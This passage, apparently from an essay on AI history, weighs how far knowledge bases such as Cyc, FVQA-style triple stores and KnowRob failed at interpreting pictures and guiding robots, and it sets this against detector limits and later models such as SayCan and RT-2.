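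Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores are poor estimates of what the models of late 2026 can do. The altered photographs are likely to remain informative for longer, because training on ordinary pictures rewards a model for answering that a dog has four legs. These failures aren't evidence for knowledge bases, because a default rule that dogs have four legs would give the same wrong count unless some program had first reported the fifth leg.

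### Failed, or seldom tried

It is harder to say how far knowledge bases failed at perception, because few people tested them thoroughly. Wang and colleagues noted in 2016 that systems combining a knowledge base with visual question answering were still relatively rare. Later systems mostly used triples. None of the systems Yang and colleagues compared used Cyc, so the results do not show whether logical rules would help a program interpret a picture. Cyc's main contribution to robots seems to have been the vocabulary that KnowRob borrowed.

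The evidence of failure is strongest for systems in which a detector passes names to a store of triples and a program looks up facts about them. Competent teams tried this repeatedly on public tests. FVQA's score of 12% on answers outside the picture and the small gain from KRISP's graph both count against the approach. But some of the failure was due to the detectors of the time. Those used by Wang and colleagues could name only 326 kinds of object, so they could not identify most of the things in a kitchen drawer, whatever the knowledge base contained.

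There is hardly any evidence that knowledge bases have, strictly speaking, failed on robots. KnowRob and RoboBrain worked in their builders' demonstrations. But no experiment like KRISP's has kept the robot, cameras and tasks the same and compared results with the knowledge base present, scrambled and absent. SayCan and RT-2 don't provide that test, since they used different robots and far more training data, and neither included a knowledge base for comparison. Robot experiments are also slow and expensive. The RT-2 team ran about 6,000 trials, which KnowRob's builders could hardly have matched in a university kitchen. By the time detectors could reliably find a spatula, the same kind of training had produced models that could also describe what a spatula is for, so researchers had less reason to connect the older systems to better detectors.
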